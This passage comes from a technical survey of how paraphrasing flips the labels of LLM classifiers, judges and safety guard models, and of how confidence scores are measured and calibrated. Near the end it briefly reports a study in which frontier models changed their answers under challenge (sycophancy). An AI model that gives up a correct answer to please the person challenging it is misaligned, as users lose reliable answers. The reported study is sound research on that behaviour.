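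The high rates in the other two ranges may rest on very few replies. The 83.33% for LLaMA Guard 3 8B matches 5 flips out of 6, and two other rates match 10 out of 13 and 5 out of 14. Pinneri and Louizos report an average flip rate of 44.5% for this model, but they weight the three ranges equally, regardless of how many replies each contains. If 96 of every 100 replies scored as safe and two fell in each of the other ranges, the flip rate across all replies would be about 2.9%.

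Some of the flips may also have happened because the paraphrase changed the meaning. One small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote and checked the paraphrases. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were nearly identical in meaning by the human ratings. Counting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but it then accepted just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. The share of good pairs was probably higher than 64% in the guard study, because the candidates there were written as paraphrases.

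Changes in tone are a particular problem in this task. In one printed pair, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" becomes "They should go back to their own country," and LLaMA Guard's safety score falls from 0.50 to 0.02. The new sentence is a familiar taunt against immigrants, so a moderator could reasonably treat it differently from the bureaucratic original.

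Further training can lower these rates. Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard model to give all paraphrases of a reply the same target score. When the target was the mean score, flips became rare, but the models moved towards labelling everything safe and lost accuracy on another safety benchmark. A more cautious target cut LLaMA Guard's three-range average from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%. The gain did not fully extend to the unusual styles. There, flips among replies first scored as safe became more common for three of the six models.

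### Rewording a question with fixed answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan's chest X-ray benchmark keeps each image the same and rewords the question about it. It has 26,850 questions with an average of 3.5 paraphrases each. Flip rates on the questions from a Boston hospital ranged from 3.3% for a specially trained version of MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM.

The kind of rewording made a large difference:

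| Kind of paraphrase | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Replacing a term, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung" | 6% to 8% |
| Changing the sentence structure | 10% to 15% |
| Reframing whether something is present | 25% to 35% |

One example of reframing changes "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the two questions as equivalent, but the second arguably requires less evidence for a yes. A careful radiologist looking at a faint shadow might answer no to the first and yes to the second. Some flips in the last row could therefore be sensible answers to a slightly different question.

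General-purpose models also flipped often on the 500 questions in this benchmark that had caused the most flips across models, at rates of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers ran these models only on those questions, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models flip on ordinary ones.

A low flip rate can also hide a serious fault. When the researchers replaced each X-ray with a blank grey image, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer 85% of the time. At least some of its consistency seems to come from guessing based on the question alone, which is useless for diagnosis even if the answers are stable.

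Opinion questions have no correct answer, so consistency is one of the few things a researcher can test. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions, with five human-checked paraphrases each, and required an answer of Yes, No or Neither. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B were the most sensitive to wording. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that alignment training and reasoning design affect consistency more than size does. The results may suggest this but don't establish it, because the five models differ in all of these respects at once.

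### Free-form answers graded as right or wrong

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,781 factual and mathematical questions. The models wrote free-form answers instead of choosing labels, and the researchers graded the answers for correctness. The results are only indirect evidence about classifiers, because a model that must produce a name or a number can go wrong in many more ways than one choosing between two labels.

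Paraphrasing usually changed accuracy by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. But 4% to 48% of paraphrase sets, depending on the model and benchmark, had conflicting grades, meaning that the model got some wordings of a question right and others wrong. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, had conflicting grades on 30% of sets in SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, and 15% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its majority-vote accuracy on SimpleQA was still within 0.1 points of its original accuracy.

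A low conflict rate is not always a good sign, because a model that gets the same grade on nearly every question will rarely have conflicting grades. LLaMA-3.1 8B had conflicting grades on only 4% of SimpleQA sets, but it answered 0.9% of the questions correctly. In a related test on part of the same benchmark, it did not attempt 95% of the questions.

Grading answers as correct or incorrect also hides some changes. If the correct answer to a problem is 20, and a model answers 12 to one wording and 15 to another, both are marked incorrect and the change isn't counted. In a classifier with several labels, a similar change from one wrong label to another would be a flip.

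### The tests side by side

| Study | What changed | Models and items | Measure | Result | Control for random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Instruction | 25 judges, 880 items, one paraphrase each | Excess pairwise flip rate | 18.1 points on coherence, 3.4 to 5.7 on the other tasks | Identical prompts repeated |
| *Jagged Judges* | No rewording; random string added | 9 judges, 14 tasks, mostly 100 items each | Verdicts that differ from the first | 2.4% to 11.8% | Identical prompts repeated (1.1% to 11.7%) |
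| Pinneri and Louizos | Reply being checked | 6 guard models, ToxiGen replies | Any-flip rate by score range | Under 1% for high safety scores, 24% to 83% elsewhere | Safety score read as a probability |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Question about an X-ray | 9 models, 26,850 questions, 3.5 paraphrases on average | Flip rate, unclear whether per item or per paraphrase | 3% to 37% | Temperature zero or deterministic settings |
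| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Opinion question | 5 models, 200 questions, 5 paraphrases each | Several stability measures | DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash most stable | Deterministic settings |
| Faghih and colleagues | Question with a free-form answer | 13 models, 2,781 questions | Sets with conflicting grades | 4% to 48% | Deterministic decoding |

### What task, scale and model size contribute

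A finer rating scale produces more flips if every change in rating counts as one. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the coherence ratings into two labels, the excess fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Coherence still had the largest excess of the four tasks, but it was only slightly above the 5.7 points for factual accuracy.

*Jagged Judges*, by contrast, found that judges' verdicts on items from the same datasets usually changed less on a five-point scale than with two labels. When identical prompts were repeated on WildGuard, a safety dataset, 6.4% of two-label verdicts changed, but only 1.6% of five-point ratings did. This is probably because a rating had to move by at least two points to count as changed. An operator who blocks everything rated 4 or higher should count how often ratings cross that cut-off, whatever the size of the move.

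A test with only two labels can also miss changes in confidence. If rewording turns a confident "yes" into a less confident "yes", the label stays the same, whereas on a five-point scale the same shift might change a 5 to a 4. The low rate for relevance in JudgeSense could mean that rewording has little effect on judges in that task, or that a choice between A and B is too coarse to show the effect.

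How often labels change also depends on the task, even when the label scale is the same, though the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of tasks. The Meta researchers asked judges about responses to political prompts from a single collection. Repeating an identical question changed 0.1% of two-label verdicts on whether a response hedged, but 8.0% of those on whether it refused the request. The refusal question probably produced more close calls.

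Results vary as much between judges as between tasks. On coherence, the excess in JudgeSense ranged from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for Llama 3 8B. A published average for a similar task is therefore a weak substitute for testing the chosen judge.

JudgeSense includes three sizes of Qwen3. The raw flip rates fall with size on every task, but the excess shows no consistent trend, so Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that size did not predict stability. The table gives the excess in brackets after each raw rate, with a dash where the repeat baseline was above 10%.

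| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 44.0% (–) | 42.4% (–) | 29.6% (27.2) |
| Factual accuracy | 14.8% (6.0) | 11.2% (4.2) | 4.8% (4.4) |
| Preference | 23.1% (–) | 13.1% (5.0) | 4.6% (2.7) |
| Relevance | 13.0% (3.2) | 6.8% (0.4) | 4.8% (3.6) |

Much of the fall comes from the repeat baseline, the rate at which a model's answer changes when the prompt is identical. On factual accuracy, this rate was 8.8% for the 8B model and 0.4% for the 32B model. The smaller model also gave more unreadable answers. An operator who switched from the 8B to the 32B model would therefore see far fewer changed labels, even though the larger model may be just as sensitive to wording. The smaller models' figures may also understate their sensitivity, because noise reduces the measured excess over the baseline.

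Faghih and colleagues find a similar pattern in six sizes of Qwen-3. On GSM8K, the share of sets with conflicting grades fell from 48% at 0.6 billion parameters to 16% at 32 billion. Part of this fall occurred because accuracy rose from 63% to 94% over the same range, leaving fewer wrong answers to conflict with right ones. Letting the models reason at length before answering made them more accurate and more consistent on average, but considerable instability remained.

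The X-ray results conflict on whether the smaller model is steadier. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's main results for the Boston questions, MedGemma-4B flips less than the larger MedGemma-27B (6.7% against 10.6%). In a separate analysis of 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present, it flips more (18.2% against 9.4%). Those questions would make up about three quarters of the Boston set, so an any-flip rate of 18.2% among them would put the overall rate at 14% or higher, at least twice the 6.7% in the main results. The two analyses must differ in how they count or in what they include, and until that difference is explained, neither shows which size is steadier.

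Newer models are not reliably more consistent either. Among the 16 judges with interpretable results on all four JudgeSense tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest average excess and Llama 4 Scout had the highest, and both are recent models. Rewording changed 2.4% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's factual verdicts and 16.0% of its coherence ratings. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 4.0% and 26.4%, but it ran at its provider's default temperature and changed 8.4% of its coherence ratings even when the prompt stayed the same.

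## Where the confidence number comes from, and what it can tell

An operator who labels each item once can't see whether a different wording would have changed the label, so they usually rely on the label's confidence number instead. That number can come from the model's label scores, a figure the model states in its answer, agreement between repeated runs, or a second program trained to spot errors. These sources can disagree about the same item, so a finding such as "low-confidence answers flip more often" depends on which source the researcher used.

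### Label probabilities

The program that picks the label already has the rescaled label probabilities, and it can reduce them to a single number in several ways. With p₁ for the largest probability and p₂ for the second largest, the common choices are:

top probability = p₁

top-two margin = ln p₁ − ln p₂

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ (summed over all labels)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has an equal share, so low entropy means high confidence. Some papers use the plain difference p₁ − p₂ as the margin.

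With two labels, p₂ is 1 − p₁, so every measure depends on p₁ alone. As p₁ rises from 0.5 to 1, both versions of the margin rise and the entropy falls.

| Top probability | Difference p₁ − p₂ | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 | 0.06 |

Sorting items by any column therefore gives the same order of certainty, so the operator of a yes/no classifier can use any column to find the least certain tenth.

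With three or more labels, the measures can disagree about which item is more certain. If one item has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, the first looks more certain by top probability and by entropy (0.74 against 1.07). But the margin between its top two labels is only 0.02, against 0.17 for the second, so a slight shift in the scores would flip its answer. The margin is probably the better choice when flips are the concern.

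Label probabilities need no extra model run, but the operator needs access to them, and published accounts conflict on which commercial services provide it. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study done at Amazon, list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's hosting service Bedrock among the interfaces that don't return token probabilities. This is too broad for OpenAI, because Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used token probabilities from its model GPT-4o in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, got only labels from the models they ran on Bedrock. OpenAI's Decisions API returned a probability in the billing example described earlier, though a provider may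 compute such a figure in its own way. Access can differ between one company's models and change with a new version, so an operator should check the documentation for the exact model and send a test request.

Even with full access, the probabilities may do little to help an operator tell right answers from wrong ones, because they can be near 1 for both. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, most tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option, while the untuned versions spread it more.

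### Why the probabilities approach 1 after written reasoning

For a model that reasons before it answers, the chance of a label for the item as a whole is an average over all the reasoning texts the model might have produced:

P(label | item) = Σ P(reasoning | item) × P(label | item, reasoning)

A single run gives only the label's probability after one particular reasoning text. Suppose 60% of the possible texts lead to "yes" and 40% to "no", and each makes its own conclusion 99% certain. The overall chance of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, but every run gives a confidence of 0.99, whichever label it produces. This is because the uncertainty is in which reasoning the model writes, and the label's probability is calculated after that reasoning is written.

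*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reasoned about and answered 200 mathematical questions with images repeatedly, with all its earlier text still in the prompt. The first answer had a probability noticeably below 1, but after one round the probabilities rose almost to 1 and stayed there. On a different set of questions, the final probability tended to be higher when the reasoning mentioned the predicted answer more often, even if that answer was wrong.

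Wang and colleagues measured the same effect in LLM judges. They asked GPT-4o which of two responses was better and calculated the standard deviation of its verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. On one benchmark, this averaged 0.065 when the model answered directly and 0.002 when it wrote a short explanation first. Leaving out the explanation also raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5% when the researchers used the full probabilities. But it lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2% to 68.6%, so dropping the reasoning to get a more informative number can make a judge less accurate.

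### Confidence stated in words

You can ask any model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its label. This works through every interface and adds only a few tokens. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests without reasoning, asking for both used 1.7 times as many tokens as asking for the label alone, mostly because the prompt was longer.

Models reuse a few confidence values, which limits where an operator can set the cut-off for abstaining. When the open model Qwen3-32B sorted 872 film-review sentences into positive and negative, it stated only eight different values, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. An operator can't use stated confidence to separate the items in that group. Withholding the least certain 23.6% of labels gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available cut-off withheld 39.7% and gave 98.7%.

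The confidence a model states may also be unrelated to whether its answer is correct. Müller and colleagues asked models to answer science and mathematics questions and then rate their answers. They found no meaningful relation between the ratings and correctness in any of the instruction-tuned models. For OpenAI's open reasoning models, gpt-oss, the ratings were somewhat more closely related to correctness on the harder questions.

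Merdjanovska and colleagues reduce the bunching by using the probability of each digit. If the model writes "95", it might have given the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, and the units digit 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2. The weighted figure is:

10 × (9 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.3) + (5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 87 + 4 = 91

On the film reviews, this calculation turned eight confidence values into 630. The operator could then reach 98% accuracy by withholding 28.1% of labels instead of 39.7%. The calculation treats the two digits as independent, which isn't quite right, because the model picks the units digit after seeing the tens digit. It also needs token probabilities, which some services don't provide.

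### Agreement among repeated samples

A developer can run the same prompt several times with some randomness, take the most common label, and use its share of the runs as the confidence. This needs no access to probabilities. For a reasoning model, it also samples different reasoning texts, so it estimates the overall average that a single run misses. In the 60/40 example above, about six runs in ten would give "yes". Müller and colleagues drew ten samples per question and found this share the best calibrated of the four methods they tested on long answers. (Agreement across paraphrases is a related signal, but it varies the prompt as well.)

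Each additional sample takes more compute, but using few samples limits the confidence number to a few possible values. With five runs and two labels, the more common label's share can only be 1, 0.8 or 0.6.

In *When Models Hesitate*, a student workshop paper at the ACL conference, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) calculated the entropy of the answers from five runs. They gave 130 prompts to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, for 520 combinations. The prompts were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions, and instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits.

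All five runs agreed in 421 cases, and 40 of those answers (9.5%) were wrong. In the other 99 cases, the majority answer was wrong 61 times (61.6%), so any disagreement was a strong warning. But the share of runs that agreed was a poor estimate of the chance of being right. The accuracies that Arana and colleagues publish for different cut-offs imply that when four of the five runs (80%) agreed, their answer was right slightly less than half the time.

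The 40 unanimous errors matter more to an operator. On each, the model gave the same wrong answer in all five runs, and it would probably have done so in another five. Repeated sampling detects uncertainty when the answer varies between runs, but it misses errors the model makes consistently.

### A separately trained estimator

With a few thousand answers marked right or wrong, a developer can train a second program to predict which answers are wrong. One kind, called a probe, is a small classifier that takes the LLM's internal activations as input. Another is a separate language model that works from the text. A probe requires access to the LLM's internals, which in practice means using an open model, but it adds very little computation per item.

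The source of the estimator's input determines what it can detect. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested two probes on short factual questions. P(IK) uses the activations at the end of the question, before the model has answered. It can learn which questions are hard, but it gives every answer to a question the same confidence. In a filter, it would give "safe" and "unsafe" the same confidence for a given message. SAPLMA uses activations from the end of the answer, and its confidence did respond to changes in the answer.

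Xia and colleagues trained and tested the estimators on questions from the same four datasets, so their results don't show how well a probe would work on a new topic or kind of message.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence numbers can be good in two separate ways. They are well calibrated if they match accuracy, so that about 90% of the labels with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. They rank answers well if errors have lower confidence than correct answers, whatever the values are.

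The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the items into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (items in group / all items) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 items. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95 and gets 51 right, which is 85%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.65 and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

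The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every error ranks below every correct answer, and 0.5 is the value expected from random numbers. The classifier above gave 23 wrong answers and 77 correct ones, which form 1,771 pairs. The error has lower confidence in 714 pairs, and 823 are ties, so the AUROC is (714 + 411.5) / 1,771, or 0.64.

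The table keeps the same labels and changes only the confidence numbers.

| Confidence for the 60 items (85% right) | Confidence for the 40 items (65% right) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

In the second row, the classifier reports its overall accuracy as its confidence for every item. These numbers are perfectly calibrated but don't help in deciding which labels to withhold. In the third row, the numbers greatly exaggerate the accuracy but rank the items as well as the original numbers do.

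Real estimators can also be well calibrated but poor at ranking errors. Xia and colleagues tested several on science questions and averaged the results over 11 models. A score based on the model's attention patterns had an ECE of 0.02 but an AUROC of only 0.55, while SAPLMA had a much worse ECE of 0.15 but an AUROC of 0.75. SAPLMA would therefore be the better choice for an operator who wants to send the most likely errors to a person.

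Müller and colleagues warn that the ECE can make a model look better than it is, especially when the model is accurate and always very confident. A classifier that is right 96% of the time and always reports 0.97 has an ECE of 0.01, but a confidence score that never changes can't help anyone find the 4% of answers that are wrong. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou also object to using calibration as the main test, partly because the result depends on which items the researcher uses.

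Of the AUROCs that Arana and colleagues report, the 0.656 for multiple-choice questions is a fairer guide than the 0.963 for instructions with a constraint. Multiple-choice questions are the task in their study most like classification. For the constraint tasks, a program first checked whether each response obeyed the constraint, and the entropy measured how much the results of those checks disagreed. The entropy was therefore already based on information about which responses were correct, and an operator who had such a check wouldn't need the entropy.

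### Three of the sources on the same classification tasks

Merdjanovska and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of confidence measures for LLM classifiers. They tested label probabilities, confidence figures stated by the model, and repeated samples, but not a separately trained estimator. The tasks were to classify sentiment (with two labels and with five), the topic of a question, and the match between a product and a search. The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, and the number of tokens used relative to asking for a label alone.

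| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | Selective accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 0.652 | 1.0 |
| Label token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Stated figure | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Stated figure, digits weighted | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Figure stated for each of two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
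| Average of four stated figures | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |

Selective accuracy here is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. It averages the accuracy of the remaining labels as the operator withholds more and more of the least confident ones.

Weighting the digits raised this measure by 2.3 points over the stated figure, at no extra cost, and gave the best result in the table. The gain was measured on only one model, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the other model in the study, did not provide token probabilities. The weighting improved the AUROC by only 0.9 points and barely changed the ECE, so much of the benefit probably comes from breaking ties among large groups of items. Random numbers also had a better ECE than most of the real methods, which is another reason not to choose a method by calibration error alone.

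The ranking depends on how the researcher draws the curve between the available cut-offs. Agreement among four samples came first with straight lines (0.808) but last with steps (0.683). Merdjanovska and colleagues argue for steps, because there is no cut-off between tied items. An operator could get intermediate results by withholding a random part of a tied group, so steps may slightly understate performance. But the straight line also climbs to 100% accuracy where the operator withholds everything, and that 100% is only a convention. For a method that gives most items the maximum confidence, this last stretch adds a large area under the curve, based on accuracy that no operator could obtain.

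With reasoning switched on, the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's label probabilities fell from 0.623 to 0.529, barely better than chance, as expected from the averaging argument above. Müller and colleagues, however, found that the reasoning versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave better calibrated and less extreme probabilities than other tuned models, and suggest that these models weigh several options before settling on one. They measured calibration on exam-style questions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but given both, an operator has to test a reasoning model's probabilities on the actual task.

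### Temperature scaling

If a classifier is overconfident, a developer can correct the numbers afterwards. Temperature scaling, which Arana and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Guo and co-authors, divides all the label scores by one constant T before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses T on a set of items with known labels, usually as the value that gives those labels the highest overall probability. For two labels and a margin m:

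confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

| Margin | Confidence before scaling | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

Every number drops towards 0.5, but the rows stay in the same order. A margin of zero stays at zero, so no label changes. An operator who withholds the least confident 20% of items would withhold the same ones with or without scaling, and the AUROC is also the same.

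Scaling does change which items a fixed cut-off withholds. A confidence of 0.9 requires a margin of 2.2 before scaling and 4.4 with T = 2, so more items fall below 0.9. The operator could have withheld exactly the same items by raising the original cut-off. In a binary task, scaling can make a confidence of 0.9 correspond to 90% accuracy, but it doesn't improve how well confidence separates errors from correct answers.

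With more than two labels, temperature scaling can change how items rank by confidence. Suppose there are three labels, and the two lower logits are 1 and 10 below the highest for one item, and both 2 below it for another. The items' top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79 before scaling, but 0.62 and 0.58 with T = 2.

Xia and colleagues tested Platt scaling, a similar method that multiplies by one constant and adds another. When they applied it to the probability of the model's written answer, the AUROC stayed at 0.68 on science questions and 0.84 on questions about less popular facts. The ECE improved from 0.39 to 0.28 on the less popular facts but got slightly worse on the science questions, from 0.08 to 0.10, so even calibration doesn't always improve.

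### Whether rewording shifts the confidence

Confidence is of limited use for warning that an answer might change with rewording if the confidence also changes with rewording. Xia and colleagues tested whether it does by giving 11 models the same questions with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They then calculated the standard deviation of each question's confidence across the versions.

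| Source of confidence | Science questions | Less popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written answer | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stated figure | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.11 | 0.08 |

These shifts are mostly small, and Xia and colleagues conclude that most methods are robust to rewording. Still, a standard deviation of 0.06 is enough to move an item's confidence from 0.88 to above a cut-off of 0.9 under some of the ten wordings.

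The figures probably understate the problem for a classifier. They include only the versions that produced an equivalent answer, so they leave out flips, which in a two-label task always move the probability of the original label across 0.5. The researchers also reworded only the instruction, and rewording the item can have a much larger effect, as it did on the guard model's scores for the two refusals described earlier.

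A steady confidence number isn't necessarily a better one. On the science questions, Platt scaling cut the standard deviation from 0.06 to 0.01 by squeezing the numbers into a narrower range, without changing their ranking. The confidence a model states is steady for a similar reason, since a model that nearly always writes "95" will write it under most wordings.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues studied confidence and rewording together by having the open model MedGemma 4B decide whether a patient's chart contained the information needed to carry out an instruction. For items that kept their label under three paraphrases of the prompt, the margin between the two label probabilities was mostly close to 1. It tended to be smaller for items whose label flipped. But the rank correlation between margin and stability was only 0.204 (p = 0.056) on at most 100 items. A correlation that weak could be due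 to chance, and even if it is real, the margin would miss many of the flips.

They also tried to reduce flips directly. An LLM proposed new prompts, and a program kept the ones that scored best on accuracy and stability, weighted equally. Compared with choosing prompts for accuracy alone, this lowered the flip rate in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The largest drop was for Llama-4 Maverick on the chart task, from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy also fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. The new prompt may have pushed the model towards the same answer for nearly every item, which would fit an accuracy close to 50% on a yes/no task.

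## Whether flips fall mainly on low-confidence answers

When Kolbeinsson and colleagues used MedGemma 4B to read patients' charts, the margin poorly predicted which labels would flip. This is surprising because answers with small margins should flip most easily. The size of this effect depends on how far rewording shifts the margin, and on whether it shifts the margins of confident answers as much as those of doubtful ones.

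### A simple model of flips

Suppose each rewording adds a random amount to an item's margin, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The label flips if the shift goes against it and is larger than the margin m. The chance of this is:

flip probability = Φ(−|m| / s)

Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The table gives results for two labels, with small shifts (s = 1) and large ones (s = 3).

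| Confidence | Margin | Flip chance, s = 1 | At least one flip in five paraphrases, s = 1 | Flip chance, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 0.62 | 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 43% |
| 0.73 | 1 | 16% | 58% | 37% |
| 0.88 | 2 | 2.3% | 11% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 16% |

With s = 1, an answer with a confidence of 0.62 flips more than 200 times as often as one with a confidence of 0.95. But even an answer with a margin of zero flips only half the time, because half of all shifts are in its favour. The model therefore predicts that most low-confidence answers will not change under any single rewording.

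Part of this argument holds for any distribution of shifts. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves, for image classifiers, that a label can flip only if the change in its own score and the largest change in any other label's score add up to at least the original margin. The proof uses only arithmetic on the scores, so it also applies to LLM classifiers. If "yes" leads "no" by 3, and a rewording lowers the score of "yes" by 2 and raises the score of "no" by 0.5, "yes" still leads by 0.5. According to the paper, checking this rule on data can't validate it, because the arithmetic guarantees the result. Experiments are needed to measure how large the shifts are.

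### When confident answers flip

If s is 3, an answer with 0.95 confidence flips 16% of the time, the same rate as an answer with 0.73 confidence when s is 1. Shifts this large do occur. The guard model described earlier had a margin of 3.9 for "safe" on one harmless refusal and leaned towards "unsafe" on another. With s = 1, a label with that margin would flip about once in 20,000 rewordings. Either s is much larger for that model, or some rewordings cause far bigger shifts than expected under a bell curve.

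Confident answers can also account for most of the flips because there are so many of them. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 items, 100 with a margin of 0.5 and 900 with a margin of 3. With s = 1, about 31 of the low-confidence labels flip and only about one of the confident ones. With s = 3, about 43 low-confidence labels flip and 143 confident ones. A low-confidence label is still nearly three times as likely to flip, but 77% of the flips fall on confident answers. A study can therefore find both that low confidence raises the risk of a flip and that most flips happen at high confidence.

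Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged the answers of eleven frontier models and found that the effect was several times larger near a model's decision boundary. Yet items on which the model was certain still contributed about half of the total effect in the cases where it was greatest. These proportions may not hold for paraphrases, which don't pressure the model to change its answer as a challenge does.

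### Shifts that favour one label

Under the bell curve, a rewording is as likely to move the margin towards a label as away from it. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found a more regular pattern in models that read both images and text. Adding irrelevant text changed a margin of m to roughly am + b, with the same a and b across items, so a scales all the margins and b shifts them all towards the same label.

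In this case, an item flips if its original margin was between zero and −b/a. For example, if a is 0.8, b is −0.8 and positive margins mean "yes", every "yes" with a margin below 1 becomes "no", and no other label changes. If a "yes" and a "no" both have a confidence of 0.62, only the "yes" flips. Flips are still concentrated at low margins, as the paper found across its models and benchmarks, but an operator would need to know the label as well as the confidence to predict them.

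LLM judges also show one-sided shifts. Weng and colleagues added metadata, such as version numbers and review notes, to a safety policy without changing its requirements. The additions flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. They suggest that the judges treated the official-looking details as a sign of strictness.

### Spelling errors in French

The most detailed count of where flips fall comes from surface edits. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six open models on French questions with two to five answer options. The seven tasks were:

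- rating the satisfaction in a product review
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- reading comprehension
- choosing the most plausible continuation of a text
- mathematics
- choosing the more moral of two actions
- deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

The researchers dropped apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), dropped accents ("ecole" for "école"), or replaced letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. They left numbers and other critical parts alone. Each question had a lightly edited version and a heavily edited one, which kept the light edits and added more. The heavy edits changed about 10% of the words, or 5% for apostrophes. Two LLMs screened every question. Three people who read French also reviewed a random sample of 210 questions and, before any discussion, all gave the same rating to 98% of the edited versions.

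The models scored the options directly, without reasoning first. For each model, Yu and colleagues took the questions it had originally answered correctly and sorted them by margin, the difference between its two highest probabilities. They split the questions into four equal groups and counted the flips in each, meaning correct answers that became incorrect. The group with the smallest margins contained between 63% and 97% of the flips, compared with the 25% expected if margin made no difference.

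The table covers the 3,360 test questions. The first figure in each pair is for light edits and the second for heavy ones. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts for heavy edits.

| Model | All labels that changed | Share of correct-to-incorrect flips in the lowest-margin quarter | Flip rate in that quarter | Flip rate in the other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2%, 5.9% | 92%, 86% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
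| Qwen3-14B | 3.4%, 4.9% | 96%, 83% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2%, 4.5% | 92%, 94% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.6%, 11.5% | 73%, 63% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.2%, 6.7% | 97%, 85% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.8%, 5.4% | 94%, 87% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 2,485 of the original questions correctly. Heavy edits turned 115 of these answers wrong, and 99 of those were in the quarter of answers with the smallest margins. That is 16% of the roughly 621 answers in that quarter, compared with 0.9% (16) of the other 1,864. Answers in the lowest-margin quarter were almost nineteen times as likely to flip, but 84% of them stayed correct.

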